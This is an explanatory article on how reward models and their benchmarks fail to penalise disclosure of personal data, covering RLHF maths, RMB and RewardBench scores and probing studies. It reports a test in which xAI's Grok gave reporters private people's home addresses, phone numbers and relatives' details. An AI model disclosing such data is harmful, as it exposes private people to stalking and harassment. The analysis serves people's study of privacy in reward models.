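# Privacy leakage that reward models fail to penalise in language model outputs

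## What reward models score and what counts as a privacy leak

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Chatbot developers use reward models as a less expensive substitute for human judgement. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and developers then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, on far more answers than anyone could read. The policy has already learned from large amounts of web text, which contains real people's names, home addresses, phone numbers and emails, and it can reproduce some of them word for word. Whether it does so when a user asks depends partly on which answers the reward model scores highly.

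Personal data, or PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) separates direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as gender or physical appearance, which identify someone only in combination. It cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population. A privacy leak is an answer that discloses personal data when the person has not agreed to it and the setting does not justify it. Many disclosures are therefore acceptable. A restaurant wants people to have its phone number, and a man who asks a chatbot to put his own address at the top of a letter has agreed to see it there.

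Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the mobile number of a former colleague, who is a private person. The chatbot could give her real number, make up a number with the right count of digits and a plausible prefix, or decline and suggest going through a mutual friend. Only the real number exposes her, though the invented one is false and may belong to a stranger. A scorer that receives only the prompt and the answer can recognise the refusal because it contains no number, but it cannot tell from the text whether a number is real or invented.

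### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs. For each prompt, a human or an automated judge looks at two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single score, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links the scores to the probability that a judge picks the chosen answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$:

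$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

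$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the loss directly shows only which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher, not whether an answer is good in absolute terms. A high score for the answer with the colleague's real number would therefore mean that it resembles answers that won their comparisons, not that anyone had judged it acceptable. A leaking answer can win a comparison against a worse-written answer that also leaks.

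### Where the score goes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

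Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without the penalty ends up exploiting its errors.

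The KL penalty is easy to mistake for a privacy safeguard. It holds the policy near its starting point, whatever the starting point's habits of disclosure were. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Lambert derives, and from it follow the odds between any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

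Let $a$ be the answer with the real number and $b$ the refusal. If the two score the same, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If $a$ scores 0.1 higher, which is only a 52.5 per cent preference under Bradley-Terry, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the odds of disclosure rise by a factor of about 7.4. This value of $\beta$ is realistic, since *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used it in its own RLHF runs. Actual training stops short of the optimum, so the factor is only illustrative, but a small and possibly accidental difference in scores can still change behaviour substantially.

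Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without training the policy further. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Malik and colleagues, who drew 16 candidates per prompt, class it as a method of using more computation at the time of answering. How often it selects a leak depends on how often the policy writes one and on where the reward model ranks it.

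Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the score replaced by a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since the start. The practical difference for privacy lies in which answers receive a signal. Under RLHF the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, including a phone number that appeared in no comparison. Standard DPO works only on the answers in its dataset, so if none of them leaks, nothing pushes directly against leaking.

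Some training uses a verifiable reward, which comes from a rule instead of a learned model. The rule might check whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer contains the known solution. Developers often pair such rules with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used a rule that gave an empty answer to a factual question 0, an answer containing the correct string 1, and anything else 0.1. In a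 group of four with one correct answer, that answer's advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The rule checks a non-empty answer only for the correct string, so an answer that contained the string followed by somebody's home address would also earn 1. They also set the KL penalty to zero, which Lambert says is common in this kind of training because rules are harder to exploit than learned scores.

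### Three kinds of leak

Experiments on this subject use the word "leak" for quite different events, and a scorer would need different information for each.

One kind of privacy leak is the repetition of a secret from the prompt. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tests for this by having a user tell the model a piece of private information, stress that it must stay private, and then ask the model to reveal it. A scorer that receives the whole conversation could recognise the leak by matching the string in the answer against the string in the prompt, provided that it also takes account of the instruction to keep the information private. When the conversation has only one user, however, the person asking also supplied the secret, so it may be unclear who is harmed. The harm is clearer when an assistant holds one person's details and reveals them to another.

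Another kind of leak is the recall of a memorised record, a piece of training data that the policy can reproduce, whether or not it ordinarily does. Lukas and colleagues distinguish three attacks by what the attacker already has. In extraction, the attacker needs no knowledge of the training data and collects whatever personal data the model outputs. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with the name removed and tries to recover the name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidate names. The distinction matters because the harm often comes from linking a name to its context. A reader learns much more about someone from their name in a sentence about chemotherapy than from the name alone.

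To recognise recall, a scorer would need access to the training data or a list of true records, because the form of an answer doesn't show whether it was memorised. Even a correct email address is weak evidence of memorisation when it follows the usual pattern of first name, dot, surname, because a model can guess it. Zhang and Mireshghallah discarded such addresses from their test for that reason. They could tell recall from invention only by checking answers against the source corpus and against decoy addresses that never existed. An ordinary reward model has neither the corpus nor the decoys. Its weights may hold some of the same records, because it starts as a language model trained on web text, but the training loss doesn't favour using them unless the comparisons happen to reward doing so.

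The remaining event is the doxxing-style answer, which finds or compiles a private person's contact details or whereabouts for someone else. This doesn't require memorisation. A chatbot with web search can assemble the answer from public pages, and each piece may be harmless until combined with the others, as with the quasi-identifiers above. Scoring such an answer fully would depend on whether the target is a private person, whether the details are correct, where they came from and how the person asking is connected to the target. The prompt may contain some of this information ("my ex" indicates a relationship), but often it contains almost none. A scorer could still be useful without all of it. For example, it could give low scores to any answer that supplies a home address for a named individual with no evident public role, and accept some false alarms. Because this would be a rule about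 requests, it would penalise the colleague's real number and the invented one equally.

Software that tags personal data helps only partly with all three. Lukas and colleagues report that a modern tagger found 97 per cent of names in clinical records and 80 per cent of care unit numbers, and that publicly available taggers miss anything that takes understanding to spot, such as a description of someone's appearance. A tagger also recognises only form, so it can establish that a string looks like an email address, but not whether the address is real, whether the policy memorised it or whether this user should have it. Wide circulation does not settle whether the user should have it either. Lukas and colleagues argue that an address known to many people within a group of colleagues still does not count as public.

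### Which comparisons carry a privacy signal

A reward model could still learn a general aversion to disclosure if its training pairs taught one. Whether they do follows from the score difference. Suppose, to simplify, that the score splits into a general quality term and a privacy term:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the answer discloses personal data without warrant and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that training has to find. The gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is then

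$$\Delta = q(x,y_c) - q(x,y_r) - \lambda\big(d(x,y_c) - d(x,y_r)\big)$$

When both answers leak, or neither does, the last bracket is zero and $\lambda$ vanishes from the loss. The pair is equally consistent with a severe penalty, no penalty or a bonus for leaking. Differentiating the loss gives the same result in the form that training uses:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda} = \big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(d(x,y_c) - d(x,y_r)\big)$$

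A pair of answers affects $\lambda$ only if they differ in disclosure. Training raises the penalty if the judge chose the clean answer and lowers it if the judge chose the leaking one, perhaps because that answer was more helpful. If the judge chooses the leaking answer in enough pairs, the penalty becomes a bonus. The same holds if disclosure comes in degrees, so that an answer with a number and an address counts for more than one with a number alone. The signal from each pair is then proportional to the difference in disclosure.

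Real reward models do not keep quality and privacy in separate terms, which weakens one step of the argument. A million comparisons about cooking and code do not directly teach a reward model about phone numbers, but they may well train it to score complete, specific answers above evasive ones, and this can carry over to the request about the colleague. Comparisons that favour refusing dangerous chemistry questions may have the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. Mixing quality and privacy also makes even the informative pairs ambiguous. The real number and the refusal differ in disclosure, but also in length, tone and apparent helpfulness, and one label cannot show which difference decided it. The real number and the invented one also differ in disclosure, but a judge who does not look the number up cannot label the pair on that basis.

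## Requests for a stranger's contact details: what reward models prefer

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, would give out the home addresses of ordinary people. Its reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version, with very short requests for an address. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported that Grok immediately gave a correct and current home address for ten of them. It gave a formerly correct address for seven and a correct work address for four. For a dozen others it gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright once. These figures add up to 34 rather than 33, so either some answers fall into two groups or "a dozen" is approximate.

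Grok often gave more than the reporters asked for, including current phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. On most subjects, a judge would rate an answer higher for being this thorough. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined similar requests, citing privacy. Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the names, how it checked the addresses or how many requests it put to the other chatbots. The counts are therefore good evidence that Grok disclosed addresses readily, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so for a randomly chosen person.

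The OECD's public monitor of harm from AI classified the case as an incident, meaning harm that had already happened (*Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, 2025). The entry relied on press articles, so it doesn't independently confirm Futurism's numbers.

The addresses came at least partly from the web. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, points out that in Futurism's screenshots Grok cited a data broker as the source of some of the home addresses. Such brokers copy public records, link them to a named person and sell the result, often for a few dollars or less. Dupré answers the defence that the information was already online by saying that the broker sites are crowded and hard to search, whereas Grok combined their data with social media profiles, workplace websites and school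 records in one answer.

Doxxing-style answers, which give out a stranger's contact details, should be the easiest privacy leaks for a reward model to catch, because the request is explicit and the answer shows a private person's name beside a street address.

For two of Futurism's requests, Grok displayed an "Answer A" and an "Answer B" and let the user choose. Both were lists of names, contact details and addresses. Developers can use such choices as comparisons to train a reward model, though Dupré has no evidence that xAI did so here. If it had, the choice could not have taught the reward model to favour refusing, because both answers disclosed personal details. It could even have taught the model to favour accurate disclosure. According to Dupré, one list contained the correct current address of the person the reporters had named, and a user who wanted that address had a reason to pick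 that list.

None of this establishes why Grok behaved as it did. xAI has not published its reward and did not answer Futurism's request for comment. The cause could be a reward model that favoured complete answers, a search tool with no restrictions on broker sites, or a missing filter. Dupré found that xAI promised "model-based filters" against classes of harmful request in its model card, a public document about a model and its safeguards, but did not list requests for personal information among them. The other chatbots' refusals are just as hard to explain, since a filter outside the model can block an answer regardless of how the reward model would score it.

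### Directions instead of an address

Sherman also ran a small test, asking Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for a home address without naming anybody. All four refused, but without a name they had no address to disclose, so his result isn't comparable with Futurism's. It is more informative that when he asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might look, both described the kinds of public record and commercial service that hold home addresses. Gemini named particular people-search companies straight away, while ChatGPT did so only after another request.

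A scorer that checks answers only for personal data would flag neither reply. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) describes a language-model judge for auditing chatbot answers. The judge addresses this problem by labelling separately whether an answer discloses a concrete private fact about a person and whether it gives practical help in obtaining one. Under these definitions, Gemini's list of companies would not count as disclosure but would arguably count as assistance.

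The disclosure label also applies to any value that has the form of personal information and that the answer links to a person, whether the value is real or invented. This avoids having to look anything up, and it makes sense for an auditor who wants a consistent count. PrivacyEvalClaw's judge is a purpose-built auditor with written definitions, but an ordinary reward model has only what it learned from comparisons, and the way to find that out is to have it score answers.

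### Rewriting an answer to see what moves the score

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a method that works on any reward model because it needs only the model's scores. The method takes two answers that the model has ranked, changes a particular aspect of one, and checks whether the ranking stays the same.

It starts with a prompt $x$, a higher-scoring answer $y_+$ and a lower-scoring answer $y_-$. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of 15 attributes on which answers can differ. Eleven concern content or style: correctness, relevance, helpfulness, informativeness, clarity, verbosity, complexity, coherence, engagement, assertiveness and appropriateness. The other four have more to do with caution: harmlessness, neutrality, sensitivity and "avoid-to-answer", which is whether the answer dodges the question. "Appropriateness"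 covers politeness and style. "Sensitivity" covers whether an answer touches on personal, sensitive or private information, and is the nearest thing on the list to privacy. (GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that helped to compile the list, had proposed "privacy" as an attribute, but the final list has no separate entry for it.)

For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the words in the answer that bear on it. It then rewrites the answer around those words, making $y_+$ worse on that attribute or $y_-$ better. This gives 15 altered versions of each answer, which the reward model scores. For an altered version $y_+'$ of the higher-scoring answer, the preference flips if

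$$r(x,y_+') < r(x,y_-)$$

or, written in terms of how much the rewrite costs, if

$$r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_+') > r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)$$

The left side is the drop in score that the rewrite causes, and the right side is the answer's original lead. A rewrite that flips the preference, which the paper calls a counterfactual, suggests that the attribute mattered to the original ranking. A rewrite that leaves the order intact, called a semifactual, suggests that the attribute mattered less.

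Jiang and colleagues applied this to three small open reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Two, which the paper calls v1 and v2, were versions of the same 0.4-billion-parameter DeBERTa model. The third had 1.4 billion parameters and used the Pythia language model. The researchers drew 500 comparisons from each of three public datasets, kept those on which all three reward models agreed, and counted how often each attribute's rewrite flipped the preference.

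On one dataset, the "harmless" half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection of human comparisons, v2 behaved differently from the other models. Rewrites that made the preferred answer worse flipped v2's preference most often when they concerned harmlessness, avoid-to-answer, sensitivity or neutrality. Each model's ranking of the 15 attributes by flip rate on these rewrites can be compared using a correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The rankings for v1 and the Pythia model correlated at 0.68, but v2's correlated with v1's at only 0.16 and with the Pythia model's at 0.10.

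### The phone-number example

To illustrate the difference between v1 and v2, Jiang and colleagues picked one comparison from the harmless data. They ranked the attributes for each comparison by how far the rewrites moved the score, then chose the comparison whose rankings agreed most closely with the two models' general rankings. It concerns a phone number, and one answer avoids giving out private information about the number while the other tries to find detailed information about its owner.

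Both v1 and v2 scored the protective answer higher. GPT-4o then made that answer worse on each attribute in turn, with these results:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that lowered the score most | appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness, informativeness | sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance |
| Rewrites that fell below the answer seeking the owner's details | all five | sensitivity, informativeness |

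Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 "does not identify privacy concerns" and instead scores answers on their manner and helpfulness, whereas v2 takes harmful and sensitive content into account. In their view, both models ranked the answers the same way, but v2 did so on a more trustworthy basis.

That reading is plausible for v2, but the results for v1 don't fully support it. The sensitivity rewrite also flipped v1's preference, and it is second on the paper's list of changes that lowered v1's score. If v1 were insensitive to private information, the rewrite should not have changed its score much. v1 differs from v2 in that other changes, such as a less polite tone, were also enough to reverse its ranking.

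The number of flips is an unreliable measure of how heavily each model weighs an attribute, because it also depends on how far ahead the protective answer was before the rewrite. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protective answer led by 0.3 under v1 and 1.5 under v2, and that a rude rewrite reduced that lead by 0.5 under both. Only v1's preference would flip, although both models would penalise rudeness equally. Ranking the attributes within each model avoids this problem, and the rankings show a milder contrast, with sensitivity first for v2 and second for v1.

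The sensitivity rewrites also don't isolate privacy. Another of the paper's examples is a question about betting on dog fights. GPT-4o's sensitivity rewrite of the worse answer added details on how to spot a winning dog, which are sensitive in some sense but don't identify anyone. Answers in the harmless data are usually no more than a few sentences long, so a rewrite aimed at one attribute can easily change several others.

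Another test in the same paper complicates the claim that v1 scores replies by their manner. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 replies from the harmless data, along with versions to which GPT-4o had added a disrespectful phrase. v1 scored the rude version higher in 51 per cent of cases and v2 did so in 56 per cent, so neither consistently penalised rudeness. If manner determined v1's scores but not v2's, v1 should have favoured the original reply clearly more often than v2 did.

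The paper uses only comparisons on which all three reward models agreed, so it excludes any case in which v1 preferred the leaking answer and v2 preferred the protective one. Such cases would be the most direct evidence of a reward model that fails to penalise disclosure. The phone-number example is not one of them, because v1 ranked the two original answers correctly.

A narrower finding still holds. Under v1, a refusal that was impolite or overconfident scored below an answer that tried to find a stranger's details. During RLHF, the policy writes many different answers, and some of its refusals will be clumsy. If the competing answer is fluent and discloses personal details, v1's scores would push the policy towards disclosure, even though v1 would rank a well-written refusal above both. A reward model can therefore pass a test that uses only polished refusals and still give the wrong signal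 on the answers a policy writes during training.

### What the training data may explain

The two DeBERTa models have the same architecture, so their training data is the natural place to look for the cause of the difference. Jiang and colleagues report that only v2 had trained on the harmless comparisons. The v2 model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists HH-RLHF among four training datasets and compares the models on held-out pairs from each:

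| Held-out comparisons | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to questions, with web sources) | 61.13% | 61.57% |
| Summaries | 72.23% | 71.47% |
| Synthetic instructions | 99.94% | 99.88% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 55.62% | 69.25% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On the first three datasets, v1 and v2 score within one percentage point of each other, but v2 is almost 14 points ahead on HH-RLHF. Training on summaries and factual questions left v1 little better than chance at predicting which answers people preferred in conversations about help and harm. This fits the argument that a reward model learns to penalise something only when its training comparisons are relevant to it.

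This evidence comes from only two models. The 69.25 per cent on HH-RLHF includes comparisons about helpfulness and many kinds of harm, and there is no separate figure for requests about personal data. The v2 model could have learned a general preference for cautious answers that happens to cover phone numbers, rather than a specific preference against disclosing personal data. Distinguishing the two would take many more pairs, including requests where giving the number is fine, such as a restaurant's.

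The models are also old. The commit history in OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) dates v2 to 1 February 2023, and both versions are tiny by current standards. Jiang and colleagues included two stronger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, in part of their work. These preferred the rude version in only 30 and 15 per cent of the 110 cases, which suggests that newer models make fewer mistakes about tone. But both made the same mistake as v2 in scoring the dog-fight answer higher once it gave more detail on picking a winner. Jiang and colleagues did not test either model on the phone-number example.

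A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that probes newer reward models on personal data in this way. Recent privacy tests examine the models that write answers. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) ran 16,105 samples through 11 language models, including GPT-5 and several Llama and Qwen3 models, to test whether they kept to limits on how much detail to disclose. Two language-model judges checked every output. This kind of test shows how a model behaves after training, but gives little evidence of which answers a reward model would have favoured during training.

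### What developers publish about these requests

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, requires the assistant to decline when a user asks for someone's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (version of 27 October 2025). The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. Grok's answers to Futurism would clearly have broken this rule.

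Under the rule, an assistant should supply a public official's office number but not their personal one, and it should be able to list estate agents with their business contact details. Refusing either permitted request also counts as a violation. A separate provision lets the assistant reformat or translate sensitive material supplied by the user, which would cover the user's own address at the top of a letter.

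One of OpenAI's examples shows how this might translate into comparisons. A user asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company, to propose a business partnership. The approved answer declines to provide the private details and offers another way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks both a bare refusal and a plan to collect the data from professional networking sites and a city property map as violations. A judge who followed the rule would put the approved answer above both. Comparing it with the collection plan would teach a reward model about privacy, and comparing it with the bare refusal would teach it about usefulness. However, OpenAI does not rank the two violations, and a reward model has to score both. If the refusal scores lower because it is unhelpful, the rule against over-refusal ends up favouring the collection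 plan.

The privacy rule's examples also don't make clear whether the assistant may answer Sherman's follow-up question. In the forbidden plan, the assistant sets out to gather particular people's addresses itself. ChatGPT told Sherman in general terms where to find addresses, including in property records, and no example covers such a request.

A published rule does not show how a model was trained. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it omits the exact training recipe for any given behaviour. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's account of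 its own limits, plus unspecified small edits. None of the named changes is about privacy.

OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports, lists stronger protections for personal information published online as a key area of new work before launch. Grok's answers showed this risk in practice about ten months later. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) presents Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in training data and can distinguish an official business address from a private person's contact details. Masking reduces what a policy can memorise, but it doesn't affect addresses the policy later finds through a web search.

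A reward for privacy would need to distinguish business details from private ones, as Privacy Filter does, but OpenAI presents the filter as a tool for cleaning data, not for scoring answers. Neither OpenAI's privacy rule nor the passages on training in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* mention a privacy reward term. The academic paper *Contextual Candour* (2026) does describe one, in which a language-model judge compares each answer with a list of facts the user is not allowed to see and subtracts a penalty for any that the answer discloses.

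## What reward-model benchmarks measure about privacy

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with several answers that people or another model have sorted into better and worse. A reward model's score is the share of cases in which it ranks the better answer first. Developers can look up these scores before training, so they could use a published privacy score to spot a reward model that misses leaks.

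*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a privacy benchmark for reward models. It tested 19 models and reported results separately for twelve categories of harmful request, including privacy. Eight are reward models that score each answer, and the other eleven are language models that read two answers and name the better one.

### How RMB arrives at a privacy score

The prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Human checkers and two versions of Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, sorted the harmful ones into categories. The privacy category covers answers with sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. "Nonpublic" makes this narrower than OpenAI's rule, which also protects details already online. A literal reading might exclude a home address from a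 data broker's site. Only 40 of the 1,021 harmful prompts are in this category.

Twelve language models answered the harmful prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a harmless answer should have, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Zhou and colleagues paired answers with different scores, which gave 317 privacy pairs. They also built 83 privacy lists for a best-of-N test, each with one winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser:

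$$\text{best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{win}}) > r(x_i, y_{ij}^{\text{lose}})\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists, $P_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. A reward model fails a list if it gets any comparison in it wrong. If it got each comparison right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it would pass 64 per cent of lists with two losers and 51 per cent of lists with three. Random scoring would pass at most a third of lists.

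Human annotators agreed with one another on 86 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, while GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 78 per cent. Both figures cover harmlessness as a whole. The annotators checked a random sample of 200 pairs. A sample of that size from the full benchmark would contain only about four privacy pairs, so the quality of the privacy labels is largely unknown.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to track down a former partner who has moved away. One answer refuses in a sentence. The other urges the user to respect the ex-partner's privacy, then lists ways to proceed, including public records and a private investigator. Zhou and colleagues label both answers harmless and rate the longer one better because it offers guidance.

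RMB's labels favour the longer answer, so a reward model that preferred the refusal would lose credit. That is defensible if the user has a legal matter to settle, but the ex-partner may have moved to get away from the user. PrivacyEvalClaw's judge would arguably label the longer answer as practical help in obtaining private information. RMB's privacy score therefore mixes a preference for refusal over disclosure with a preference for guidance over a bare refusal. The published results don't separate the two, so a reward model that fails a list may have picked a leak or may only have been too cautious.

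### The privacy scores

The table shows best-of-N results for seven of the 19 models, including the best and worst on privacy. The last column is the simple mean of each model's twelve category scores.

| Model | Privacy | Published harmlessness average | Mean of the twelve categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 67.7% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 60.2% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
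| Skywork-Critic-70B | 48.4% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 48.0% | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 46.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.3% | 24.9% | 26.2% |

Starling has the highest privacy score and Llama 2 the lowest, but each model's privacy score is close to its own average. On pairs, GPT-4o has the best privacy score, at 85.6 per cent, and Llama 2 has the worst, at 59.3 per cent.

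Zhou and colleagues describe all the models as generally weak on privacy, which is fair in that none passed more than 68 per cent of the privacy lists, whereas GPT-4o passed 84 per cent of those on non-violent crime. But the models' privacy scores are not consistently below their averages. Thirteen of the 19 models score higher on privacy than their published harmlessness average, though only eight score higher than the mean of the twelve categories.

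The published average is lower than the other average for every model, and weighting the categories by size doesn't explain the gap for GPT-4o. The published averages also appear to contain at least one misprint. For the two Skywork critics, the pairwise harmlessness average is identical to the best-of-N average, although their pairwise scores in the individual categories are all much higher. Any claim that a model is better or worse on privacy than on harm in general should allow for these discrepancies.

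A separate privacy score would have been most useful to a developer for Skywork-Critic-70B. The model passed 74 per cent of the lists on suicide and self-harm but only 48 per cent of those on privacy, a difference that its average score does not show. But 83 lists give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because several lists share a prompt. The shortfall is also the largest among 19 models, so chance probably contributed to it. The three-point gap between Starling and GPT-4o is too small to mean much.

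Some of the chat models gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to judge.

A reward model's performance on other kinds of harm is also a poor guide to how it handles personal data. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models within each category and found that the privacy ranking had little relation to the rankings for specialised advice or sexual offences.

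### Does a more helpful reward model tolerate more disclosure?

Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the ten best models overall. They suggest that helpfulness comparisons favour detailed answers, harmlessness comparisons favour refusals, and it is hard to train a reward model on both styles. If so, a developer who picks the most helpful reward model may get one that is less likely to penalise disclosure of private information. Eurus fits this pattern, as it came second on the helpfulness lists but failed more than half of the privacy lists.

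The evidence for a trade-off is thin. With only ten models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Selecting the top ten also pushes the correlation in the negative direction, because a model that is weak on one goal can make the list only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 models, the published best-of-N scores for helpfulness and harmlessness have a positive correlation of about 0.55. Weak models tend to be poor at both, and any trade-off appears only among the strong ones.

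### RewardBench gives one score for safety

RewardBench gives developers even less information about privacy. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced it and used it to test more than 80 reward models. Its safety section has 740 pairs:

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or offensive requests | 200 | refusal |
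| XSTest, unsafe requests | 154 | refusal |
| XSTest, safe requests with alarming words | 250 | helpful answer |
| Do-Not-Answer, questions a chatbot should decline | 136 | harmless answer |

None of these subsets is specifically about privacy. Lambert and colleagues do not report how many of the XSTest and Do-Not-Answer items concern personal data, and they give no privacy score. Because the items and the reward models' scores are public, a developer could pick out those items by hand and calculate a privacy score.

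On the existing subsets, reward models with similar average safety scores can make opposite errors. PKU-Alignment's beaver-7b-v1.0-cost has a safety score of 81.8 per cent and Eurus-RM-7B has 81.2. The PKU model scored the refusal higher in at least 99 per cent of the dangerous, offensive and unsafe XSTest pairs, but it scored the helpful answer higher for only 35 per cent of the safe requests. Eurus got 95 per cent of the safe requests right but only about 70 per cent of the dangerous and offensive ones. If these tendencies carried over to phone numbers, the PKU model would favour withholding even a restaurant's number, while Eurus would be more likely to favour giving out a private person's.

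OpenAssistant's v2, which seemed to take private information into account in the phone-number example, scored 75 per cent on safety overall but only 40 per cent on Do-Not-Answer, which is worse than guessing.

### A high score with every privacy item wrong

RewardBench 2 (2025) covers newer reward models but also reports a single safety score. Malik and colleagues took its 450 safety items from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a chatbot should decline a request. They describe each item as having one answer that declines and three that comply. The reward model has to rank the right answer highest, so guessing would score 25 per cent. On that description, a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100 per cent, and the test would not detect one that penalised giving out a restaurant's phone number.

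Malik and colleagues were also conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. That makes the labels more reliable, but people disagree about many privacy questions, such as whether to help someone locate an ex-partner over a legal matter.

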